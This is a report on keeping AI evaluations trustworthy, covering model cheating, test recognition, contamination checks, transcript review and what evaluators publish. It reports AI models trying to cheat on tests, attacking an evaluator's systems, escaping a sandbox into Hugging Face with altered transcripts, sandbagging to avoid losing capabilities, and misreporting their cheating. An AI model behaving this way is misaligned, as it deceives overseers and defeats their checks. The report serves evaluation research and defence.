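| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
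| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

With 475 runs per model, chance could move each rate two or three percentage points either way, so the order of the three OpenAI models means little. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is harder to attribute to chance.

These percentages aren't comparable with CAISI's because AISI counted attempts that broke the rules or went beyond the task, while CAISI counted successes that defeated the purpose of the test. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and says that, as far as it knows, its reported results contain no undetected cheating. So the 14.1% for GPT-5.4 doesn't mean that anyone has overstated its hacking ability by that amount.

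AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tries to cheat, and concluded that training, including alignment training, has a substantial effect. It tested only five models from two companies, which is too few to establish this in general. NIST describes how researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly, and found that more capable models generally cheated more. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can pass an impossible test only by cheating successfully. A more capable model could therefore pass more often even if it didn't try to cheat more often.

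Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged what they did but said it was allowed, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding.

AISI also examined the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce while they work. This reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the step that the monitor had flagged, because it adjusts how much it reasons at each step. In other cases the reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action.

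Attempts can matter even when they fail. AISI had misconfigured one task, which made it impossible to solve. A model working on it tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test with deliberately relaxed safety settings broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Angulo and colleagues note a dispute about this incident. In its first disclosure, OpenAI said that the models had reached the answers, but independent investigators found that the attack was aimed at the scorer.

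### Recognising a test without knowing the answers

Evaluation awareness can distort a result even if every answer is secret and the scoring program has no faults. A model that recognises a behaviour test may behave better than it would with real users, or worse if it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. On a capability test, it could deliberately perform below its ability (sandbag).

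Current models are fairly good at telling tests from ordinary use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked up to five questions about each one, such as whether it came from a benchmark. They scored the answers using AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three closed-model families (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's), the newest model did best.

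Asking a model directly whether a conversation is a test probably shows the upper limit of its ability to tell. A model that can tell when asked may never consider the question during a real test, or may not act on it if it does. Li and colleagues measured only the ability, and they had to assume that the models answered honestly. The real conversations in their study came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

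Evaluation awareness can also be measured without asking the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. It succeeded in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the information is present inside the model, but not that the model uses it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, found that benchmarks for evaluation awareness measure different and only partly related things. A claim that a model is "evaluation-aware" therefore means little unless it includes how this was measured.

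In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported a research lab's finding that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their US counterparts within a few months. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

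It is unclear how much of this comes from publishing tests. A model might recognise a particular benchmark because it has read about it, or it might notice that a prompt is tidy, artificial and easy to grade. A new, secret test would help in the first case, but in the second it would look just as much like a test if it had the same style. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found that the signals persisted after the researchers reworded the prompts, so exact wording can't fully explain them.

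Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a set of transcripts from a short version of SWE-bench and from GDPval, a benchmark of realistic professional work. The model almost always answered that the exchange was a practical task when asked about its motivation, but usually answered that the transcripts came from a test when asked about their source. It may have remembered the benchmarks or only recognised their format. Nobody asked it to name the test, so the results don't show whether it recognised the specific published benchmarks. Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp as an example of cheating that exploits the knowledge that a task is a test.

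Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 shows how a model's awareness of being tested can undermine a good result. Apollo gave the model a reason to sandbag by telling it, in effect, that a high score might lead its developer to remove the capability or block the model's release. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 still scored between 99.6% and 100% on the sandbagging tasks. However, in 52% of the samples with this incentive, and in none of the comparison samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test.

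GPT-5.5 answered almost every question correctly, so the 52% doesn't mean that it sandbagged. The figure also isn't evidence that the model had seen the test before. The comparison samples showed no signs that the model recognised the test, which suggests that the incentive revealed it, and a model could find that incentive suspicious without having read about Apollo's methods. The other 48% may include samples in which the model recognised the test but didn't mention it.

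It is also unclear whether GPT-5.5 would answer as honestly if it believed the threat. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that its predecessor, GPT-5, sandbagged in some of Apollo's tests to avoid losing capabilities. These scores could mean that GPT-5.5 is better behaved or that it is better at noticing when Apollo is testing it.

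## How to check whether a score can be trusted

Apollo could question its own reassuring result on GPT-5.5 because it had the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Many evaluators have less, sometimes only a score on a public test. They can start with checks that need only new questions and access to the model. Later checks need complete records of each run, or permission to retrain the model.

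### Public items against fresh ones

A model that has memorised a public test should do worse on new questions of the same kind. To check for this, an evaluator writes new questions, keeps them private, tests the model on both sets in the same way and subtracts the private score from the public one.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, made such a comparison for guardrail models, classifiers that screen prompts and block harmful ones before they reach a chatbot. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of 1,300 public prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. The gap is 57.2 percentage points, and its standard error is

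√(0.910 × 0.090 / 1300 + 0.338 × 0.662 / 145) ≈ 0.040, or 4.0 points.

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 49 to 65 points. It accounts for chance in which prompts each set contained, but not for the fact that the two sets were different in kind.

Most of the harmful public prompts asked outright for something dangerous or used well-known tricks. Many of the new ones hid the request in a plausible setting, such as a security audit or a research project. In one, a person claiming to work for a supplier asks how to get into the company's vendor database. Young designed these prompts to be hard to catch. The public prompts also varied widely in difficulty. Across all ten guardrails, the error rate was 9–28% on categories from JailbreakBench, a published set of plainly harmful requests, and 57% on tricks collected from real users. Both sets were public, so exposure alone can't explain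 the difference.

The sets also differed in their share of harmless prompts, which made up about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that lets almost everything through gets the harmless prompts right, so it scores higher on the public set. Young's totals allow a rough correction, although the study's breakdown by source doesn't add up to them. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and 29–36% of the harmful new ones, so the mix explains little of its gap. The mix explains nearly all of the 26.2-point gap reported for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, which caught only about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones.

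Qwen3Guard is evidently weak against disguised requests, which matters to anyone using it. As Young acknowledges, the comparison can't establish whether the model was trained on the public prompts.

An evaluator who can train a guardrail can run a related check without writing any prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) leaves out one whole dataset at a time, trains a classifier on the rest and tests it on the missing one. The study pools 18 datasets, of which six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A classifier that learns to recognise a prompt's source can therefore often get the label right without judging the prompt. *GuardNet* (Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports the study's finding that ordinary testing, with every dataset represented in training, inflated AUROC by up to 8.4 points. The check measures how well a classifier handles an unfamiliar source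 but, like Young's comparison, doesn't isolate memorisation.

### What a matched comparison needs

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) is the best example to follow for a matched comparison. It introduced GSM1k, a private set of problems built to mirror GSM8k, a public set that OpenAI released in 2021.

Human writers saw three GSM8k problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem where the two answers differed. After a quality review, the team discarded more problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k. This left 1,205 of the 2,108 problems.

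The team then tested how well the new problems matched the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two early language models whose training data predated GSM8k did about equally well on both sets. The last test is the most useful, because a model that can't have seen the old problems should score about the same on both sets unless one is harder.

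Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8k, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size. The leading models of the time scored nearly the same on both sets. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's text tended to have larger gaps, which suggests partial memorisation, but the relationship was loose. Even Phi-2, whose score dropped 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

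A small gap between a model's scores on published and new test items doesn't rule out contamination. Zhang and colleagues thought the leading models might have seen GSM8k but been good enough to solve new problems anyway. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that training on duplicates of some benchmark items also raised scores on held-out items from the same benchmark. Scores on closely matched new items would probably rise somewhat too, so a contaminated model could still show a small gap.

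A matched version of Young's study would keep the same share of harmless prompts and the same kinds of attack in the public and new sets. People with no stake in the result would write the new prompts, and readers would try to tell the new prompts from the old ones. A guardrail trained before the public sets existed would serve as the control. The new set would also have to be larger, because at an accuracy of around 85%, an evaluator needs about 550 prompts to measure the score to within three percentage points.

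*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) applied the matched design to a subject closer to safety. It built a matching set of questions for one category of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and used four statistical tests to check that the two sets were hard to tell apart. The matching set is valid only for models whose training data ends before January 2024.

### Training dates and altered items

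If a test's items are dated, an evaluator can make a rough comparison without writing new ones by scoring items from before and after the model's training cutoff separately. The contrast in GPT-4's programming results came from a split like this. A lower score on the later items suggests contamination, but it could also mean that those items are harder.

An older model, trained before any of the items appeared, can help separate the two explanations. Suppose the new model scores 80% on the earlier items and 60% on the later ones, while the older model scores 50% and 42%. The older model hasn't seen either group, so its 8-point fall reflects difficulty. That leaves

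(80 − 60) − (50 − 42) = 12 points

for contamination to explain. The figure is only approximate, because harder items may not cost both models the same number of points.

The next check, for distributional contamination, is to alter the items in ways that shouldn't matter. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the alterations before scoring anything, so that an evaluator can't keep trying alterations until one gives the desired result. They also recommend reporting the scores on the original and altered items with their margins of error. A difference larger than chance would explain is evidence, though not proof, that the model has learned the pattern of the items rather than the skill.

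It is hard to vary a safety test without changing the property it measures. An evaluator can rename the characters in a blackmail scenario, but changing what the model stands to lose makes it a different test.

A score that stays steady under superficial changes can also be misleading. Young ran Qwen3Guard with seven instruction templates, and its accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%. The templates tested only whether the guardrail was sensitive to formatting. Young took the steady accuracy as a sign that it understood harmful content, but it had the largest drop on new prompts.

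### Marker strings

A canary string is a long random code that a test's creators put in all its files. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the code anyway, at least one such document was in its training data.

tianpan.co's *The benchmark leak* (2026) describes how to check by comparing the probability that the model gives the marker with the probabilities it gives random codes of the same length. If the marker beats all of 999 random codes, the odds of that happening by chance are 1 in 1,000. Developers of closed models often withhold these probabilities, and then the evaluator can only ask the model to recite the code, with web search turned off.

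In 2022, BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced canary strings, which are codes that mark benchmark text. *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the BIG-bench code. This doesn't show that either model trained on the test items, because blog posts and discussions also contain the code. Google filters out text that contains benchmark questions rather than all text with the code, so such posts can remain in its training data. Several later benchmarks built their own codes around BIG-bench's, so a model that reproduces only the shared part may never have trained on a particular test.

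A model that can't reproduce the marker may still have been trained on the test, since anyone can copy the questions without the marker. According to tianpan.co, this check is useful mainly because most contamination is accidental.

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs the model's probabilities but no marker. The method puts other items from the same dataset into the prompt as examples. These usually make a model more confident about a dataset it hasn't seen, but may make it less confident about one it trained on.

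Sometimes the right response to contamination is to retire the test. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI declared its own benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The decision also mattered for safety, because OpenAI tracks progress on such coding tasks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks.

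### Reviewing the transcripts

Someone has to read the transcripts to find out what a model did during a test. Agents produce far too many for people to read in full, and spot checks miss rare behaviour, so evaluators use language models to review them first.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the tool the centre used to measure how often models cheated. Three reviewer models each receive the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that test, with examples. Each reviewer rates its confidence that the model cheated from 1 to 10 and gives the numbers of the messages a person should check. CAISI counts a case as detected if the three ratings average at least 5.

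CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with a reviewer that flags too many cases. People can discard false alarms, but they won't see the cases a reviewer fails to flag. When its three reviewers disagreed, CAISI checked its instructions for unclear rules.

Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable. But published solutions may end up in training data, so CAISI suggests that benchmark creators share them only on request. Publishing transcripts involves a similar tradeoff. The SWE-bench project posts transcripts for entries on its leaderboard, and after someone discovered that models could find fixes in the software's version history, outsiders used them to assess the effect on past results. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, which would allow some of this checking while keeping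 the other tasks secret.

Transcripts can also explain why a score is too low. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide by AISI, CAISI and other evaluators, includes ready-made scanners for refusals, signs of evaluation awareness, and commands that the test machine didn't recognise. The scanner for unrecognised commands is a simple text search. If a model keeps trying to run a network-scanning program that nobody installed, its score may be low because of the missing program rather than a lack of ability.

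*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) uses the same open-source software, Inspect Scout, to compare a model's written reasoning with its final answer. A model that reasons to one answer and then gives another may be underperforming on purpose. The scanner can't establish whether the mismatch is deliberate, and it doesn't measure what happens inside the model.

Evaluators can't rely on transcripts alone when a model might break out of its test environment. Angulo and colleagues report that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, investigators found that the transcripts had been altered. Angulo and colleagues therefore want a separate record of whether anyone monitored the boundary of the environment.

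### Stronger elicitation

The evaluator should then repeat the test with more effort. OpenAI recommends using the tools, prompts and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. It cites AISI's simulated network attacks, where raising the limit on what a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so the best result was only a lower bound on what the model could do.

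The cost of each successful attack matters as well as the success rate. If an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt costs $20, an attacker needs 50 attempts on average, or $1,000. That may be a small sum compared with the damage the attack could do, even though a 2% success rate looks reassuring.

If the score doesn't rise with more effort, the evaluator can be more confident in it, at least for the methods tried. If it does rise, someone should review the new transcripts, because a bigger budget also gives the model more chances to cheat.

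### Why a low score needs its own checks

Most contamination checks are designed to detect scores that are too high. A model that refuses or deliberately fails (sandbags) may do equally badly on public and fresh items, leaving almost no gap between the two scores. Before accepting a low score on a dangerous-capability test, an evaluator should count the refusals and confirm that a person or another model can complete the tasks in the same environment. The evaluator should then try harder to elicit the capability. If the score is still low, the evaluator must still determine whether the model is sandbagging.

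Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could detect models that deliberately underperform in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The researchers, from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams. The red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three were benign, although two of these had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. The blue team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were.

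In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal states. It classified one of the five models correctly. It was suspicious of all three benign models, and the only model it was confident about deploying was a sandbagger. One of the benign models was a copy of the trusted model the team was using for comparison, with added layers that did nothing.

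In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It trained a model on a single correct demonstration of a task and checked whether the score jumped. This exposed one of the sandbaggers. The other underperformed only on capture-the-flag tasks, and the team ran out of time to train on those, so it finished with two of the five models classified correctly. Later analysis found that one demonstration would have raised the second sandbagger's score by about 35 points.

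Training recovered the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the benign ones too. One benign model gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions. A jump in the score doesn't prove sandbagging, since the evaluator may have failed to bring out an ability in the first test. The difference often doesn't matter for a decision about risk, because in either case the model can do more than the first score indicated, and the higher score is the one to use.

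The training demonstration must not reveal the answer. On a noughts-and-crosses task, training greatly improved nearly every model because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the demonstrated moves.

One blue team and a handful of models are too small a sample to give a general detection rate. The red team deliberately trained its models to underperform, which may make them harder to catch than a model that has to reason about when to fail. Training may also remove hidden triggers more easily than a model's own motive for sandbagging, and a model with such a motive might perform well during training and underperform again afterwards. Taylor and colleagues still recommend this kind of training as a short-term precaution, but it requires fine-tuning the model, which an evaluator with ordinary API access may not be able to do.

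### What to disclose with a score

A reader can't repeat most of these checks, so the report has to state which ones the evaluator ran. OpenAI lists five hazards that a report should address: reward hacking (which includes grader gaming), refusals, contamination, broken problems and sandbagging. It also wants reports to state:

- whether the evaluation compares models, estimates the most a model can do, or tests its safeguards;
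- which version of the model the evaluator tested, with which tools and safeguards;
- the budget, including the number of attempts;
- how the evaluator checked for each hazard, and how any confirmed cases changed the score.

OpenAI is advising the people who test its own models, but these requirements would expose weaknesses in its reports as readily as in anyone else's. The list covers attempts within an evaluation but doesn't explicitly require results from set-ups that the evaluator tried and then dropped. This is an important gap because readers need those results to detect selective reporting.

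Angulo and colleagues propose a shorter form to accompany each score. Its four fields cover results for different groups of items, the elicitation budget, controls for each of the five types of contamination, and whether anyone can generate new items by a published procedure. For each type of contamination, the reporter enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". An "unknown" should come with a reason: nobody outside the developer could find out, nobody checked, or the information is confidential. Requiring a reason makes it harder to present a check that nobody ran as one that was impossible.

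Few of the audited documents contained enough detail to fill in the form well. Most described the elicitation budget incompletely, only 39% fully reported results for different groups of items, and none addressed all five types of contamination.

The two coders' agreement scores for the eight items ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two zeros are misleading because almost no document mentioned those controls, and the coders mostly agreed that they were absent. The disagreement over controls for acquired contamination was more serious, and was often about whether the item applied at all. A regulator that asked outsiders to grade existing system cards could expect similar inconsistency. Having the evaluator fill in the form would work better, although someone would still have to verify the entries.

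The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, excludes the interpretation of results, along with tests of agents and attempts to break safeguards.

Neves and colleagues, who built a small guardrail called GuardNet, usefully disclosed both a possible leak in their test and a lower score on a second one. They state that a language model wrote the 50 items in the first test and may have reproduced publicly known attacks, so they also ran a separate test of 200 public prompts. One version of the guardrail had an F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, of 0.87 on the first test and 0.67 on the second.

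| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Lower score on fresh items of a different kind | Harder items, a real weakness, or contamination | Build a matched set and run an older model on it |
| Lower score on matched fresh items | Contamination | Split the items by date; alter them |
| Model recites the marker string | Training data included a page that carried it | Compare with matched fresh items |
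| Correct result by an unintended route | Answer found online, or a fault in the scoring | Close the route and rerun the task |
| Low score with many refusals | Safeguards hiding the capability | Test a helpful-only version |
| Low score with repeated tool errors | Broken test environment | Have a person attempt the task there |
| Score still rising with the budget | Weak elicitation | Raise the budget; report a lower bound |
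| Score jumps after one training demonstration | Sandbagging or weak elicitation | Use the higher score; repeat on other types of task |

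## Deciding what to publish about an evaluation and when

A thorough report explains how an evaluator ran a test and checked the score, but the evaluator still has to decide whether to publish the test itself. This decision is easier to make for one part of the test at a time, because readers need some parts much more than others and the risks of publishing them differ.

### Two reasons for secrecy

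An evaluator might withhold material to prevent gaming or misuse (using the material to cause harm). *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) gave an early account of both.

They suggested that developers and auditors guard against gaming by keeping some held-out tests private and making sure these don't overlap much with the training data. They also pointed out that someone could misuse a dangerous-capability test by fine-tuning a model on its questions to make the model more dangerous. An attacker could also reuse an evaluator's techniques for eliciting the capability. Even a bare result can be hazardous if it shows for the first time that an attack is possible.

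Delaying publication until nobody relies on the test any more avoids the risk of gaming, but often not the risk of misuse, because some information, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, remains dangerous.

The two risks also come from different people. The developer has the strongest motive to game a test, but it needs to know about a successful attack on its model to fix the weakness. An outsider with no model to promote has little reason to game the test but might misuse the attack. If an evaluator marks a file only as "confidential", its colleagues won't know who may see it or when they can release it. Recording which risk applies would largely answer both questions.

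Hiding a test doesn't remove all the pressure on developers to satisfy it. Shevlane and colleagues note that a developer that abandons every model that fails still selects for models that pass, even if it never trains on the questions. They expect this pressure to be weaker than direct training, but worry that over time the field could favour training methods that produce deceptive models.

### What to publish, part by part

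The table gives a reasonable starting point for each part of an evaluation.

| Part | Value of publishing it | Gaming risk | Misuse risk | When to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Readers can tell whether the score bears on their decision | Very low | Very low | Before the test |
| Design | Outsiders can criticise the method | Low: it shows which topics matter | Low, except for elicitation techniques | Before the test |
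| Sample items | Readers see the format and difficulty | Moderate: developers can generate similar items | Depends on the subject | Before the test, with invented examples if the real ones are dangerous |
| Full set of items | Outsiders can find errors and repeat the test | High | High for weapons and cyberattacks | After retirement, unless dangerous |
| Answer key | Outsiders can check the marking | High if answers are fixed | Often higher than for the questions | With the items, or never |
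| Scoring code | Outsiders can find loopholes | Varies with the type of scoring | Usually low | Fixed rules before the test; a judge model after retirement |
| Transcripts | Readers can spot cheating and faulty set-ups | High, because they contain the items | High where the model succeeded | A selection, after retirement |
| Results | People can act on them | Low for an overall score, higher item by item | Usually low | When the model is released, or earlier for a serious danger |

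The questions in an evaluation are usually the most sensitive part to publish when the concern is gaming, but the answers often are when the concern is misuse. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains that MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers that runs AI benchmarks, published every prompt from an early version of its safety test but withheld the models' responses. A response might, for example, name websites where criminals trade hacking tools. The team had also left specialised terms out of the prompts to make them safe to publish, and it acknowledged that this made them less effective as a test.

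*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), notes that evaluators can reduce contamination by keeping the questions, the answers or both private. Hiding only the answers can work for a hard mathematics problem, but it does little for a test of safeguards, because a developer who sees a request for bomb-making instructions already knows that the model should refuse.

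The timing of results matters because companies compete. Shevlane and colleagues worry that evaluation results for an unreleased model could alert rivals to a coming product and lead them to rush their own safety work. They suggest that developers promptly tell each other about serious alignment problems and about any model that crosses a high threshold for dangerous capability, but wait until deployment to share more.

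### How much should be public by default?

Truong and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching an output to the key, and the formula for turning marks into a score. The design is the property the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that scores reflect it. They would keep the content private and publish the whole design.

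The SAT, an American university entrance test, already works this way. The College Board keeps its live questions secret but publishes the test specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' university grades. Outsiders can argue about whether the SAT is a good test without seeing the next set of questions.

None of the four AI evaluation programmes that Truong and colleagues studied fully matches this pattern. NIST keeps its face-recognition test data secret and publishes detailed reports, but outsiders have a limited view of the task specifications. HELM, a Stanford benchmark, publishes nearly everything, which makes it more vulnerable to contamination.

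The SAT comparison is limited because students forget most of the questions, whereas an evaluator who tests a hosted model usually has to send every question in full to the developer's servers. Evaluators therefore need to replace a hidden test regularly as well as protect it. They also have less evidence to publish about the design of their safety tests. The College Board can compare SAT scores with later grades, but nobody has a comparable record of which models went on to deceive people in real use.

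*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends maximum transparency by default, with exceptions for dangerous data, attack techniques and test sets at risk of contamination. It says the public should get enough information to understand the results, but none that would aid misuse. Governments, oversight bodies and other trusted organisations may see more under suitable controls, and developers may need full details of the weaknesses found in their own models.

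These layers protect against misuse better than they protect against gaming. A developer that receives every successful attack prompt could block those prompts and change nothing else. An evaluator can guard against this by giving the developer only some of the attacks and retesting with similar ones it hasn't seen.

The exception for contamination is also large. ISED notes that a developer can use released questions to generate new training data, so withholding a few questions won't help much. It concludes that evaluators must withhold a large proportion, but gives no figure and says the right amount is actively debated. In practice, ISED's default therefore leaves most live test items private, much as Truong and colleagues want.

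They differ more on scoring. ISED wants evaluators to state the formula or code for the score, the instructions given to human markers and, if a language model does the marking, its version and prompt. Truong and colleagues count the scoring rule as content and would hide it. MLCommons hides the models that mark its current test because a developer with a copy could use them to block every answer they would fail and get a perfect score (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). Any harmful answers that the markers missed would still reach users.

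The best choice probably depends on how the test is scored. If a short program checks for a hidden string or a changed file, outsiders can help find its loopholes, as happened with CVE-Bench. If a language model does the scoring, the evaluator can keep that model private while the test is in use and publish how often its scores match people's on a representative sample.

The UK began with a more secretive policy. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, announced that it would publish only selected results and keep details of its methodology confidential to prevent manipulation. For example, it reported that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. The announcement doesn't indicate how difficult the questions were or whether they related to weapons.

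AISI has since become more open about its methods. In its July 2026 analysis of cheating, it defined the behaviour and explained how it had built and tested the monitor. It also publishes Inspect, software for running evaluations that comes with many public benchmarks. This openness is closer to the policy that Truong and colleagues recommend, and it gives outsiders much more to criticise.

### What secrecy costs

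Test questions often contain mistakes, and outsiders can't correct questions they can't see. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, cite a corrected version of GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that researchers could correct because the problems and answers were public. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original version, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected one.

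Two corrections in 2026 show that errors can persist in both public and private tests. In February, OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, and recommended abandoning it. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500, not counting any faults in the problems OpenAI didn't audit.

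In June, the research organisation Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that it had built with funding from OpenAI and kept mostly private. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

The 59.4% and 42% aren't comparable, because OpenAI looked only at problems that models often failed, where faults were more likely. It is more useful to compare what people could do about the errors. Anyone can examine the SWE-bench problems and dispute OpenAI's findings, but outsiders have to trust Epoch about most of the FrontierMath corrections and could not have found most of the errors themselves. However, Epoch could repair its test and keep using it, whereas OpenAI found that leading models had already seen some of the SWE-bench problems in training, which repairing the checks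 could not undo.

Secrecy also prevents replication. Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, runs private leaderboards called SEAL. Truong and colleagues point out that outside researchers can't verify the scores or study the errors on particular questions. They also see a conflict of interest, since the training data Scale sells may contain tasks like those in its tests. A client's model could then gain an advantage even if nobody leaked a question. NIST's secrecy about its face-recognition tests is easier to accept because NIST has no commercial stake in the results.

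Some researchers would publish everything and manage contamination by continually adding new questions. They argue that hiding any part of a test reduces scrutiny and favours whoever has privileged access. But new questions help only if developers haven't seen them before the test, so even this approach needs a short period of secrecy. The practical question is how long that period should last.

### Sealing a test and releasing it later

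Cruz and Aji propose an event modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems stay secret until the contest. It would run as follows:

1. The organisers publish the rules, computing budgets and reporting policy, and invite people to submit tasks. The authors of the tasks may not enter models.
2. A small committee chooses the tasks, puts them in an encrypted file with the scoring code, and publishes the file's hash.
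3. Developers hand over their models, or commit to a fixed version of a hosted model, before they see any tasks.
4. The organisers run every model with the same software and the same limits.
5. The organisers publish the results, followed by the tasks, the scoring code and the software.

A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. Once the organisers release the file, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody swapped the tasks after seeing the results. A matching hash doesn't show that the tasks were good or that nobody leaked them.

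The third step limits selective reporting. A developer can still train many versions and choose one using other tests, but it can't choose the version that happened to do best on these tasks. If the organisers find a scoring fault during the event, they have to disclose it, fix it and rerun every model.

Cruz and Aji acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. Organisers can't see what runs behind a hosted model, and it might change during the event, so Cruz and Aji propose labelling those results as less certain than results for models that the organisers run themselves. A small set of tasks may favour some models by chance. Nobody has yet tried the full scheme, though existing contests in translation and information retrieval already use parts of the procedure. Recruiting good task authors for an unproven event could also be hard.

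The scheme works poorly for some safety tests. Identical prompts and limits make it fair to compare models, but a test of dangerous capability needs elicitation suited to each model. An organiser could allow this under a common budget, though the results would be somewhat less comparable.

An annual event would also miss models released between contests. If outsiders find an error after the tasks become public, the developer may already have released the model based on the faulty score. Someone independent should therefore check the sealed tasks before the event.

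Some tasks should never become public. For security-sensitive material, Cruz and Aji suggest a further delay, partial redaction or coordinated disclosure to the people who can fix the problem. For questions about biological weapons, the evaluator could give the full set to another government's testing body for review and publish only a description.

### How MLCommons moved from open to private prompts

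MLCommons has used several of these options on a safety benchmark that tests whether a chatbot gives harmful responses to requests about subjects such as violent crime, self-harm and weapons.

Version 0.5 of the MLCommons AI safety benchmark, released in 2024, had 43,090 prompts, all public. MLCommons described it as a proof of concept that nobody should use to judge a model's safety, and didn't name the models it had tested. Vidgen and colleagues expected later versions to be less open, to limit gaming. They considered withholding a random portion of the prompts or certain types of prompt, or delaying publication for a period such as six months.

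MLCommons chose to withhold prompts at random for version 1.0, which it named AILuminate. Suppliers wrote a new pool of prompts, from which MLCommons drew 12,000 for practice and 12,000 for the official test. It published 1,200 of the practice prompts, which were 10% of that set and 5% of the 24,000 prompts in both sets. Developers can request the rest of the practice set, but the official set is confidential. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set.

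MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* describe four ways to take the AILuminate test: a demonstration set, an offline practice test with an open-source grader, an online practice test with the official test's private grader, and the official test, which MLCommons runs itself. Only results from the official test may be published.

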